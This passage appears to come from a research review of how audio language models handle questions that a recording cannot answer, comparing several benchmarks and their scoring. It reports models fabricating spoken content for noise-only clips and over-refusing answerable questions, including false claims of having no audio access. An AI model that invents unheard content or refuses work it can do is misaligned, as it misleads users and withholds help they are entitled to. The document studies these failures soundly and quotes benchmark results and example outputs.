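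Two examples from *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for detailed audio understanding, fit the idea that models differ in detection. The paper includes models' descriptions of the speech in two clips that contain none. For one clip, Qwen2.5-Omni reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that", and Baichuan-Omni reported a woman speaking. Gemini 2.5 correctly found no speech in either clip. The first two models have the lowest *R* scores on *What Do You Like?* and Gemini 2.5 has the highest. But two clips are very little evidence, and Gemini 2.5's poor result on SLUE-SQA-5 shows that recognising when a clip has no speech isn't enough to detect missing information.

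Huang and colleagues also tried telling models to transcribe the clip first and then answer from the transcript. Some models, including Baichuan-Omni and DeSTA2.5-Audio, improved modestly, while several others barely changed or got slightly worse. The researchers take this as evidence that poor instructions alone don't explain the failures. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because they didn't tell the models that words might be missing.

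Transcribing a recording may not help if the transcript includes a guess at the missing words. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silenced spoken numbers in test recordings and counted how often 11 speech recognisers still wrote the exact number. They chose numbers because they are usually hard to guess from the surrounding words. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, the top models wrote the silenced number about 40% of the time. The researchers attribute part of this to models having become tuned to the voices and recording conditions of public benchmarks.

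The form of the error also matters. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports what recognisers insert when a mask covers 30% of the audio. Whisper-small made 51,797 insertions, 86% of which were loops of a repeated phrase. Qwen3-1.7B made only 1,353, but 54% of those completed the grammar of the sentence. Fewer insertions are better overall, but a smooth completion, unlike a repeated phrase, leaves no sign of a fault for a model reading the transcript to detect. Neither study tested the seven models from the masking experiment, so this explanation of the weak effect is plausible but undemonstrated.

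### Whether the masked questions were really unanswerable

The test depends on the mask making the question impossible to answer. That assumption is mostly safe for *What Do You Like?*, because the favourite occurs once in the printed clips and general knowledge can't reveal which city a synthetic speaker prefers. The main doubt is whether the noise covers the whole word.

SLUE-SQA-5 is a more doubtful case. Of the 2,382 questions in its test set, 1,051 come from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. One question in the dataset asks what the Tower of London was originally used for, and a model may be able to answer it without hearing the passage. Such a reply gets no credit toward *R*, even if it is right. It doesn't follow the instruction to answer from the audio, and it leaves the user unaware that the recording lacks the answer, but this is a much less serious failure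 than inventing someone's favourite city. Asking the same questions without the recording would show how often this could happen.

A 40-second passage can also contain the answer more than once. Huang and colleagues describe masking the segments that correspond to the answer, but don't say whether they searched for every repetition, or for abbreviations or paraphrases that would reveal it. If a second mention remains, the model should answer the question, but the judge gives that answer a score of zero.

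Some questions may have been unanswerable before any masking. Shon and colleagues paired questions with passages automatically. A passage qualified if its transcript contained the answer's text, it ranked highly in two relevance searches and, for the development and test sets, at least one of three text models could recover part of the answer from it. A passage that mentions the right name or date for an unrelated reason can meet these criteria. Human annotators then picked 408 test-set pairs whose passages give enough clues to answer the question. Shon and colleagues don't say that the other pairs lack enough clues, but a sample of 1,000 must include at least 592 items from outside the verified set. If some of those passages don't support the answer, a model that says so loses points on *C*. This could account for part of the low accuracy on SLUE-SQA-5, where no model scored above 65.7.

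Huang and colleagues write that human listeners verified both the answerable and the unanswerable versions. They don't report how many people listened, how many clips they heard, how often they disagreed or how many clips they rejected. A useful check would have given people the masked clips and the questions and counted correct answers. Without figures of that kind, a low *R* on SLUE-SQA-5 is weaker evidence of fabrication than a low *R* on *What Do You Like?*

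Those problems should push *R* down on SLUE-SQA-5, yet four of the seven models scored higher there: Qwen2.5-Omni, DeSTA2.5-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and GPT-4o. Baichuan-Omni scored almost the same on both datasets. Huang and colleagues write that models have higher *R* and EAR scores on *What Do You Like?*, and they suggest that long, acoustically complex recordings make missing information harder to recognise. The average *R* is higher on *What Do You Like?*, at 21.5 against 15.0, but only because of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2-Audio. Without Gemini 2.5, the average is 14.6 on *What Do You Like?* and 15.6 on SLUE-SQA-5. Length and difficult acoustics may have hurt Gemini 2.5, but the table doesn't show that they hurt models in general.

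### What the judge rewards

The paper defines explicit repair as identifying the missing information and asking for clarification. The judge requires only that a model identify the missing information, so *R* doesn't measure how often models asked for clarification, and a model could score 100 without asking.

GPT-4o graded its own replies as well as those of the six other models, and Huang and colleagues give no figures for its agreement with human graders. It is easy to tell whether a reply contains a guess, so the lowest scores are probably reliable. The line between a full point and half a point is less clear, as GPT-4o's own reply to the steak clip shows, and a consistent bias in either direction could noticeably shift the scores of models that often decline.

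*What Do You Like?* avoids the problem of general knowledge, but it uses synthetic voices. Nesterenko and colleagues found that replacing human recordings with synthetic speech can reverse a conclusion about which system abstains better. The dataset's exchanges are also short and formulaic, unlike most real conversations.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on conversations with several speakers. In one type of case, the facts the assistant needs occur only in background speech beneath other talk, and an assistant that can't make them out should say so. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every requirement in 66.8% of all English cases but in only 19.8% of these. Since the background speech is still in the audio, a model can fail by mishearing it as well as by inventing an answer. Running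 the masking test on the same models would distinguish these two kinds of failure.

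## Questions the recording never answers, in synthesized and human speech

When a recording never contained the answer, there is no burst of noise to indicate that something is missing. Reading-comprehension researchers studied this problem in text in 2018, and the main audio experiment on it reuses their questions.

### How text researchers added unanswerable questions

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gives a system a Wikipedia paragraph and a question about it. In the first version, the paragraph always contained the answer, and the best systems eventually matched the expected answer more often than people did. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) attribute part of the systems' weakness to this guarantee of an answer, because a system could pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it.

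For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraphs don't answer. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the type the question asks for. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name. A system that just looks for the name of a law will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

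The strongest design tested scored 85.8 on the first version and 66.3 on the second, while people scored 91.2 and 89.5. The score, F1, measures word overlap with the expected answer and gives full marks for declining an unanswerable question. Declining every question would have scored 48.9 on the second version. The researchers had retrained the system on data in which a third of the questions were unanswerable, so a lack of such examples in training doesn't explain the drop.

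The three designs ranked in the same order on both versions of the test, so the old accuracy score was somewhat informative about the new one. But about half of the new test questions are answerable, and the better designs may have scored higher because they did better on those.

Training closed much of the gap. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that a later system reached 83 after its developers trained it on extra, automatically written unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* tests general-purpose models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and across those datasets more accurate models sometimes abstained better and sometimes worse. It also compares two models before and after extra training in reasoning, which raised accuracy on reasoning problems but cut appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Raising accuracy can therefore make abstention worse, at least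 in text models.

### Two systems and two prompts

Nesterenko and colleagues ran the equivalent test on speech, with questions whose answers the speaker states, implies or never establishes. The system answers in its own words instead of choosing from a list of options.

The researchers compared the end-to-end model Qwen2-Audio, which has about 7 billion parameters, with a cascade of Whisper-medium and the text model Qwen2.5-7B. They used the cascade to diagnose the end-to-end model's errors. If the text model detects from the transcript that the answer is missing, the audio contained enough information to detect this. If the end-to-end model fabricates an answer to the same question, the error must come from its reasoning about the evidence rather than from its speech recognition.

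The plain prompt asks the system to listen and answer. The permission prompt tells it to use only information from the audio and, if the audio lacks what it needs, to reply "The audio does not provide that information." This prompt makes two changes, so any improvement could come from the restriction to the audio, the permission to decline, or both.

As in the masking experiment, a substantive answer to an unanswerable question earns no credit, even if it is correct based on general knowledge. The study counts such answers as fabrications, so its fabrication rates are upper limits on how often the systems made something up.

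Grading the answerable questions was harder. The researchers first compared answers with the expected text word for word, which marked "oxygen therapy" wrong where the key had "oxygen supplementation". They then switched to a model judge, which agreed with human graders on 95% of a sample of 93 answers, and measured accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points. A grading error that large would also distort the scores developers rely on in ordinary benchmarks.

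### The result on synthesized speech

The first set has 100 questions about 40 passages that a text-to-speech system read aloud. Thirty questions ask for stated facts, 30 need an inference and 40 are unanswerable. The stated-fact questions came from SQuAD, and a language model wrote the rest. Annotators who had not written the questions then checked them.

The second set, described below, has 376 questions about human recordings. These are the results for both, in percent:

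| System and prompt | Fabrication, synthesized | Accuracy on stated facts, synthesized | Over-refusal, synthesized | Fabrication, human | Accuracy on stated facts, human | Over-refusal, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.5 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 94.0 | 80.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, permission | 17.5 | 23.3 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 79.4 | 0.7 |
| Cascade, plain | 62.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 0.7 |
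| Cascade, permission | 2.5 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 11.3 |

With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio fabricated answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions about synthesized speech. For example, it named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Martin Luther's 1521 writings. When given permission to decline, it fabricated answers to 17.5% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 61.7% of the answerable ones. The cascade fabricated an answer to only one of the 40 unanswerable questions and declined only 6.7% of the answerable ones.

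After repeating the test on human speech, Nesterenko and colleagues withdrew their conclusion that Qwen2-Audio's problem appeared to be reasoning. They had based it on the earlier results, in which a text model could detect from the transcript that the answer was missing.

### The result on human speech

The second set pairs recordings of 40 people reading SQuAD paragraphs aloud with questions from SQuAD 2.0. Of the 376 questions, 141 ask for facts stated in the recordings and 235 cannot be answered from them.

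The cascade's advantage disappeared. When allowed to decline, it fabricated answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 69.8% for Qwen2-Audio, a difference well within the margin of error. It also declined more of the answerable questions.

With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered 80.1% of the answerable questions correctly and fabricated answers to 94.0% of the unanswerable ones. Changing the prompt reduced its fabrication rate by 24 points and its number of correct answers by one, so a benchmark with only the 141 answerable questions would have shown almost no effect.

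Nesterenko and colleagues argue that permission to decline makes a system decline more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions, because the model can't tell them apart. That fits Qwen2-Audio's results on synthesized speech better than its results on human speech. On human speech, it declined 71 of the 235 unanswerable questions but only one of the 141 answerable ones. It was almost always right when it said the audio lacked the information, but it declined far too rarely. The cascade was less selective, declining 76 unanswerable questions and 16 answerable ones.

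### The 30-second limit

With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 33.3% on the first set and 80.1% on the second, while its fabrication rate was above 90% on both. Accuracy alone would make the model look much more dependable on the second set. Because the model was the same, the comparison shows how much an accuracy score can depend on the choice of test, but it can't show what improving a model would do.

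Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the low first score to a design limit in Qwen2-Audio, whose encoder processes only the first 30 seconds of a recording. The synthesized passages lasted 31 to 55 seconds, so the model never received the end of them, while the cascade received a transcript of the whole passage. For the second set, the researchers cut every recording to 30 seconds and kept an answerable question only if its answer came before the cut.

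This limit made the first comparison unfair, but it can't explain most of the low score. The model got 20 of the 30 stated-fact questions wrong. The researchers found the exact answer in the transcript for 24 of the 30, and only one of those answers fell after the cut. Even if the cut also removed the answers to the other six, the limit would account for at most seven errors, leaving at least 13 on facts in the audio the model received. The researchers reached their explanation by ruling out the synthesized voice, since Qwen2-Audio scored 90.9% on other questions about synthesized recordings cut to 30 seconds. Something else about the first set's passages or questions must have made it hard for this model.

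### The same questions in two voices

The first two sets differ in both the voice and the source of the questions. To isolate the voice, Nesterenko and colleagues found 26 paragraphs for which they had both a synthesized and a human recording. They asked the same 214 questions about each version, 88 answerable and 126 unanswerable, and cut both recordings to 30 seconds. The results are again in percent:

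| System and prompt | Fabrication, synthesized | Fabrication, human | Accuracy, synthesized | Accuracy, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, plain | 92.1 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio, permission | 78.6 | 72.2 | 87.5 | 79.5 |
| Cascade, plain | 64.3 | 87.3 | 94.3 | 71.6 |
| Cascade, permission | 11.1 | 65.9 | 86.4 | 71.6 |

When the prompt allowed it to decline, the cascade fabricated answers to 11.1% of the unanswerable questions with synthesized speech and 65.9% with human speech. It fabricated answers to 72 questions only with the human voice and to three only with the synthesized one, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Qwen2-Audio's fabrication rate did not differ significantly between the two kinds of speech under either prompt. With the permission prompt, its rate was slightly lower for human speech, the opposite of what one would expect if synthesized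 speech made missing facts easier to notice.

The cascade's text model receives only the transcript, so the voice can affect its answers only by changing the transcript. The first experiment therefore measured both how easily Whisper could transcribe a synthetic voice and how well a text model could reason about missing evidence.

In this subset, replacing human speech with synthesized speech made both systems more accurate under both prompts. The cascade also fabricated less often, but Qwen2-Audio, with the plain prompt, gained nine points of accuracy and fabricated just as often. Better speech recognition can therefore improve flagging, but only if the system uses the recognized speech when deciding whether to answer.

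*TELEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese spoken conversation, offers some support for the result on end-to-end models. Five speech models scored similarly on human and synthesized versions of the same casual conversations. The benchmark tested the quality of their replies, however, not whether they noticed missing information.

### Who wrote the questions

Comparing the three sets also gives a rough estimate of the questions' effect. When allowed to decline, Qwen2-Audio fabricated answers to 17.5% of the model-written questions about synthesized speech, 78.6% of the crowdworkers' questions about synthesized speech, and 72.2% of the crowdworkers' questions about human speech. The cascade's rates were 2.5%, 11.1% and 65.9%. Nesterenko and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio's apparently better result on the first set came from the source of the questions, and that the cascade's came mostly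 from the voice.

Their conclusion about the voice is much better supported. The comparison between question writers also involves different passages and recording lengths, as they acknowledge. Qwen2-Audio's behaviour on answerable questions changed too. On the first set, it must have declined at least nine of the 30 stated-fact questions, or 30%, to reach its overall over-refusal rate. In the two-voice subset, it answered 87.5% of such questions correctly with the same prompt and a synthesized voice, so it can't have declined more than 12.5%. Both sets of stated-fact questions came from SQuAD. Whatever made the first set hard for Qwen2-Audio may have made it decline more questions of every kind, including the unanswerable ones.

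The source of the questions probably still matters. Half of the model-written unanswerable questions were off-topic or asked about something the passage never mentioned, which makes them fairly easy to spot. Rajpurkar and colleagues found a similar effect in text, where the best system scored at least 15.4 points higher with automatically generated unanswerable questions than with ones written by crowdworkers. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for text models that look up passages before answering, places each question after a short scenario. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, while models attempted about as many answerable questions as before. Related material around a question seems to make it harder for models to detect that the answer is missing.

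Models can reliably decline to answer when the input contains no tempting wrong answer like the eagle act in the paragraph about the whale treaty. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De (2026) asked seven text models to rate speakers' pain from transcripts of neutral test sentences, which contain no information about pain. Six of them declined nearly every time, and when the speaker stated a rating, those six read it correctly in 94% to 100% of cases. High accuracy and reliable abstention can therefore go together, at least when nothing in the transcript suggests a wrong answer.

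The first set looked valid because the researchers had checked each item. An annotator can confirm that a passage doesn't answer a question, but checking items individually won't reveal that the whole set is easier to transcribe, or easier to recognize as unanswerable, than what users would say.

### How transcription errors lead to fabricated answers

When people read the passages in the second set, the cascade declined more answerable questions but also fabricated far more answers. The extra fabrications may be partly because recognisers often write a wrong word instead of leaving a gap, so a poor transcript doesn't necessarily make a system more cautious. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-based memory assistant, measured this on recordings of people reading aloud. Adding noise raised the share of wrong words from 5.7% to 10.6%, but the recogniser still skipped fewer than 0.3% of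 words, so the transcript remained fluent.

*Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the source of the synthesized recordings, gives an example. A passage says that the US Census Bureau treats the "Riverside-San Bernardino area" as separate from Los Angeles, but the speech recogniser transcribed "area" as "harry". Asked who considers the two places separate, a text model answered "riverside san bernardino harry", apparently because the question began with "who" and Harry is a person's name. The recording did contain the correct answer, but the recogniser's mistake created a plausible wrong one that was never spoken.

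Whisper made similar errors in the human recordings that Nesterenko and colleagues used, writing "Ontario" for "Monterey" and "Can Balik" for "Khanbaliq". Such errors could also hide evidence that a question is unanswerable. Many SQuAD 2.0 questions differ from the paragraph by a single name, number or opposite. If a question asks about a name that isn't in a garbled transcript, the text model may treat the name as one the recogniser misspelled and answer anyway. This explanation is untested. Giving the text model a correct transcript of each human recording would test it directly, but the researchers don't report doing this or how many words Whisper got wrong.

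Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, put the errors in the question instead. They converted Korean questions to synthetic speech, added noise, transcribed the audio and gave the transcripts to four text models along with a correct written passage. At the highest noise level, all four models kept about 67% of their score on error-free questions, even though some had much higher scores to begin with. Using a stronger text model therefore did little to recover information lost in transcription.

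Small transcription errors could lower scores substantially. One error turned a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into a question about the "first dynasty". In the 1,206 cases where the transcript was wrong by exactly one character, one model's F1 score was 0.647, compared with 0.819 on correct questions overall. A sensible reply to the garbled question would be to ask which dynasty the user meant. Jung and Choi used only answerable questions and did not measure whether the models asked for clarification.

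Warning the models that the question might contain transcription errors made almost no difference to the two largest models and made the other two slightly worse. However, the warning included an instruction to infer what the user meant, which encouraged guessing. An instruction to ask about anything doubtful might work better.

In the same study, the end-to-end model Qwen2.5-Omni beat a cascade built on a matching text model at every noise level, and its lead grew as the noise got louder. In English, however, Billa found that cascades performed better in noise. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of noise, so neither design has a general advantage. Billa also warns against comparing Qwen2-Audio with a cascade that uses Qwen2.5-7B, because Qwen2-Audio contains an older text model. Nesterenko and colleagues made that comparison, so some of the difference between their two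 systems may come from the text models. This doesn't affect the comparison of one system's results across two voices.

### Whether a better recogniser would help

Nesterenko and colleagues found that a text model given transcripts of a clear synthetic voice fabricated answers to only 11.1% of the unanswerable questions. If the speech recogniser handled human voices equally well, the rate for human speech might fall close to that. This is evidence against their conclusion that a better recogniser won't solve the problem, which they drew because the cascade of recogniser and text model did as badly as Qwen2-Audio when humans spoke the same questions.

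Some recognisers handle synthesized and human speech about equally well. The human recordings used in the later study come from *DUAL* (Lin, Chuang and colleagues, 2022). One recogniser got 15.6% of words wrong in *DUAL*'s synthesized recordings and 61.7% in the human ones, and the score of a cascade built on it fell from 56.7 to 17.3. Another recogniser's error rate rose only from 10.5% to 11.3%, and its cascade's score fell slightly, from 65.7 to 64.2.

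Wu, Rallabandi and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *HeySQuAD* when people read the questions aloud. A text model scored 93.7 on the original written questions, 77.7 on transcripts from a small speech recogniser, and 92.2 on transcripts from a large version of Whisper. Both studies measured only answers to answerable questions, but they make it likely that the jump from 11.1% to 65.9% reflects the particular recogniser as much as the difference between human and synthesized speech.

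### How far the findings extend

Both systems that Nesterenko and colleagues tested use small text models from the Qwen family. Qwen2-Audio dates from July 2024, according to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, and its developers had described a successor by September 2025 in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. The 94.0% figure therefore does not estimate how often current models fabricate answers.

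The researchers also tried only two prompts, and wording can matter a great deal. When De used prompts that invoked authority, one text model's abstention rate ranged from 18% to 100% across phrasings with the same meaning. Qwen2-Audio's results might have improved with a better prompt or worsened with a pushier one. Instead of testing more wordings, the researchers looked for a remedy in the model's internal signals.

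In all the recordings, a person or a machine read English text aloud. In ordinary conversation, people hesitate, interrupt each other and leave things partly unsaid, which makes speech harder to transcribe and may make it less clear whether somebody has answered a question.

The questions are also unusual. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) finds that the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 mostly imitate a confused questioner, whereas those in QuAC, a dataset of written dialogues, mostly ask for facts that the text could have included but didn't. Asking what time a meeting starts when nobody on the recording mentioned it is more like the QuAC questions. Crowdworkers wrote the SQuAD 2.0 questions to mislead, so fabrication rates could well be lower for everyday questions.

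## Benchmarks of unanswerable and misleading audio questions

Nesterenko and colleagues tested two systems, too few to show whether a model's accuracy predicts how it handles unanswerable questions. Four larger benchmarks each test 10 to 16 audio models on unanswerable or misleading questions. None of these benchmarks masks a word in a recording. They differ in what makes a question unanswerable, and a model's score can depend heavily on that choice.

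### Counting only the items a model got right

*AQUA-Bench*, which Kuan and Lee published in January 2026, starts from ordinary multiple-choice questions, such as which animal is making a sound. Kuan and Lee make each question unanswerable in three ways. They remove the correct option, so that a dog barks but the options are a cat, a bird, a lion and a frog. They replace the options with ones of the wrong kind, such as colours or professions. They also ask about something that can't be determined from the sound, such as the dog's colour. In each case, the correct answer is an added option, "None of the above" or "Unanswerable".

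A model might fail the spoiled question because it never recognised the bark. To rule this out, Kuan and Lee report conditional accuracy, which counts a spoiled question only if the model answered the original correctly. If a model answers *O* original questions correctly and rejects the spoiled versions for *B* of those, its conditional accuracy is *B*/*O*.

This design is useful here because every item that counts is one on which the model has already shown that it can identify the sound. If that ability were enough, conditional accuracy would be close to 100% for every model. These are some of the results for animal sounds, in percent:

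| Model | Originals | Correct option absent | Options of the wrong kind | Question the sound can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BALSa-MA | 96.4 | 74.9 | 90.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4 | 20.5 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-Audio | 94.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 55.3 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1 | 51.0 | 86.1 | 80.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 |
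| LTU | 5.0 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 66.7 |

BALSa-MA and Qwen2.5-Omni were equally accurate on the original questions, but BALSa-MA was more than three times as likely to flag that the correct option was missing. Kuan and Lee also developed BALSa-MA, so its training may suit their test unusually well. Qwen-Audio was nearly as accurate as both on the original questions but rejected almost none of the faulty answer lists.

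Audio Flamingo 3 did worst. If there were 360 animal questions, which would fit the percentages, it named the animal in 279 and then rejected the spoiled version only once or twice in each case. It almost never chose "None of the above", even when the other options weren't animals. One passage in the paper reports that this model scored 99.1% on unanswerable questions made from MMAU, a broader benchmark of audio understanding, but the results table lists that score for Audio Flamingo 2 and 9.8% for Audio Flamingo 3.

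The gap between accuracy and rejection depends strongly on the case. Across the 16 models, median conditional accuracy on animal sounds was about 20% when the correct option was absent and about 53% in each of the other two cases. Only the third case involves missing evidence, so Qwen2.5-Omni's 86.5% there is more relevant to a user who asks for a fact the recording lacks. Its 20.5% reflects a tendency to choose from whatever list it receives.

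The multiple-choice format probably inflates the models' scores. As Nesterenko and colleagues point out, an "Unanswerable" option is itself a hint, and a model that has to pick an option can't invent an answer, as a voice assistant can. They also describe adding the "none" option only to the spoiled versions. A model that picked it whenever it appeared would score 100% in all three cases, and its results on the originals wouldn't reveal the habit. No model went that far, but a weaker tendency to pick the option could still raise a score.

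Conditional accuracy is also unreliable for weak models. LTU got only 18 animal questions right, so its 61.1% is 11 out of 18, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. For strong and weak models alike, Kuan and Lee don't report how often a model rejected the spoiled version of a question it had got wrong. If it did so just as often, getting the original right doesn't help predict whether the model will reject the spoiled version.

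### Questions that give themselves away

Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 86.5% of the animal questions that can't be answered from sound, but it declined or flagged at most 2% of the masked clips in Huang and colleagues' test of favourite foods, drinks and cities. The "Unanswerable" option explains some of this difference, and the questions may explain more. A model can tell from the words "What color is the dog?" that no sound recording will help. A question about the second speaker's favourite food is ordinary, so the model can only discover from the recording that the answer is missing.

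A test with free-form answers gives some support to this explanation. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) asked ten models 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips of music, environmental sound and speech. They wrote every question to elicit an unsupported claim, and a model judge checked each reply for one.

Half of the questions concern the recording. Some presuppose something absent from the clip, such as how many times a cat meows when there is only a doorbell. Others contradict or deny what the clip contains, for instance by claiming that a speaker never mentions William when the speaker does. The other half ask for outside knowledge. Some request obscure facts, cite an invented source or contain a false claim about the world. Others ask for what Soi and colleagues call unknowable provenance, such as who recorded the sound of breaking glass and with which microphone.

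A model can recognise a provenance question as unanswerable from its wording, but it has to listen to the audio to find out that a sound or word is absent. Qwen2.5-Omni made unsupported claims in 1.4% of its replies to provenance questions and 49.6% of its replies to questions about absent sounds or words. Seven other models also did worse on questions about absent sounds or words, by at least 12 percentage points. The remaining two models had similar rates on both kinds of question, roughly 35% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 49% for MiMo-V2.5.

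Listening may not be the only difference. A question about a cat's meows implies that there is a cat, and a model may accept that premise even if it has detected that there isn't one. Under the instructions for knowledge questions, the judge also accepts a guess about provenance if the model labels it as a guess.

The overall rates ranged from 36.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni to 74.8% for MiMo-Audio, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 36.5%. These figures don't estimate how often users encounter fabrication, because people rarely ask about an invented reference work. They also combine very different results. On questions about the content of the recording, Gemini made unsupported claims in 73.6% of its replies about music, 62.6% about environmental sound and only 9.5% about speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate for speech was 37.2%.

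Gemini's 9.5% is good evidence that a recent model can check a misleading question against what a speaker said, but weaker evidence that it can detect lost words. When a user wrongly claims that a speaker never mentions William, the name is in the audio, so the model can use it to correct the user. If noise covers the name, the model has to detect that a word is missing.

### Asking what was said when nobody spoke

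*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes two speech tasks in which the requested words don't exist. One asks what the speaker says in a clip that contains only noise. The other asks what the woman or the man says when nobody of that gender speaks. Both questions sound ordinary, so a model can detect the problem only from the audio.

The other eight speech tasks have answers. A model must judge whether two voices overlap, which of two words comes first, how many times a word occurs (in two formats), which of two instances of a word is faster or louder, and whether a written transcript matches the recording after the researchers have swapped or deleted words. All the speech comes from Common Voice, a collection of short recordings, so Nesterenko and colleagues describe these as tests of perception, which don't require a model to judge what a longer passage establishes.

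The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column is the plain average of the eight answerable tasks.

| Model | Answerable tasks | Only noise | No speaker of that gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-Audio | 65.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 55.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 47.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-Audio | 39.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 39.5 | 8.4 | 82.6 |
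| Llama-Omni2 | 37.1 | 99.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-Omni | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pengi | 20.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.5 | 2.1 | 7.6 |

MiMo-Audio was the most accurate model on the answerable tasks but scored near zero on the other two. Some of the replies that Zhao and colleagues print for one noise clip were fabricated. MiMo-Audio reported the words "Thank you for watching!", Phi-4-Multimodal reported a request to subscribe for more videos, and GPT-4o-Audio produced a sentence about rising tuition costs in higher education. Step-Audio-2 correctly answered that there was white noise.

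But a model can score near zero on these tasks without fabricating nearly every time. The same list of errors includes Kimi-Audio's generic refusal, "I don't know", and Pengi's reply, "static", which is a fair description of the clip.

Llama-Omni2's 99.9% is also suspect. In the example the paper prints, the model replies that it has no access to the recording, which is untrue and which the paper lists as an error. But with 192 noise items and three runs, even one wrong reply would have put the score below 99.9%, so the automatic scoring must have accepted this reply, and perhaps many others like it. Kimi-Audio and Llama-Omni2 each did very well on one of the two tasks and badly on the other, so even a high score on one kind of absent speech is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

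### Declining what the recording answers

Zhao and colleagues also measure over-refusal, showing the rates for speech in a colour-coded chart and describing the pattern in words. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused often on most tasks, and Qwen2-Audio did so on counting and comparing speeds. Phi-4-Multimodal, Kimi-Audio, MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-2 almost never refused.

Refusing to answer can push a model's accuracy far below chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 9.8% of the questions about overlapping voices, while random guessing would get about half right. It replied to one of these questions that, as an AI, it had no access to external audio files. When asked what the woman says in another recording, it requested the audio.

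That last reply looks like conversational repair, but the model was supposed to have the recording already. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.6% on the animal questions in *AQUA-Bench*, so it can process sound. Either something in the speech prompts triggered the refusals or some of the audio never reached the model. If audio was missing, the model's requests would have been reasonable, and the low score would reflect a fault in the test.

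Over-refusal makes correct refusals hard to interpret. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models remember spoken conversations spread over many sessions. In the longest version, the model receives about 20 minutes of synthesized user speech and then a spoken question. It may have to recall what somebody said, which voice said it, in what tone, or what sounds were in the background.

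The benchmark has 669 answerable questions and 130 unanswerable ones, which were made from answerable questions by removing the evidence. In some cases the session containing the evidence was deleted. In others the words were kept but the voice was changed, so that the model could no longer tell which of several users had said them. The model is prompted to reply "insufficient evidence" if the conversation doesn't determine a unique answer. The judge gives no credit for a bare "I don't know" or a claim of being unable to hear, so a correct reply has to state that the evidence is insufficient.

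The 15 models declined, on average over mid-length histories, 34% of the unanswerable questions about tone, 34% of those about background sound, and 20% of those about what somebody said. They were also far less accurate on answerable questions about tone and background sound than on those about what somebody said. Sethu and colleagues conclude that the models were declining questions they couldn't process, rather than detecting that evidence was missing.

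Their error analysis supports this. With the longest histories, ten models refused in 1,595 of 4,740 attempts (34%) at answerable questions about voices, tone and background sound. They correctly declined about 31% of the time on the unanswerable versions. The comparison is rough because the first figure includes claims of being unable to hear, which don't count towards the second. Even so, a refusal from an average model gave the user very little information about whether the evidence was there.

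### How scoring treats an honest "I can't tell"

Hallucination benchmarks that check only for the correct answer may make models look less reliable than they are. Soi and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies by eight open models to questions in *HalluAudio*, and another 1,000 to questions in AHa-Bench, an earlier benchmark of mostly yes-or-no questions. Human annotators read each reply in full and marked whether it contained an unsupported claim. On both benchmarks, the annotators found substantially less hallucination than the original scoring indicated.

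The difference arose because the original scoring could count replies as hallucinations when they admitted uncertainty, corrected a misleading question or gave a true but incomplete answer. Pengi's "static" is a reply of this kind. Ordinary accuracy tests can similarly lower the scores of cautious models.

Checking only for the correct answer can also miss hallucinations, because a reply can give the right "yes" and then add invented details. In these two samples, the first error was larger. Accuracy-centred benchmarks therefore don't overstate every model's reliability. They overstate it for a model that guesses when it can't hear, but can understate it for one that says it can't.

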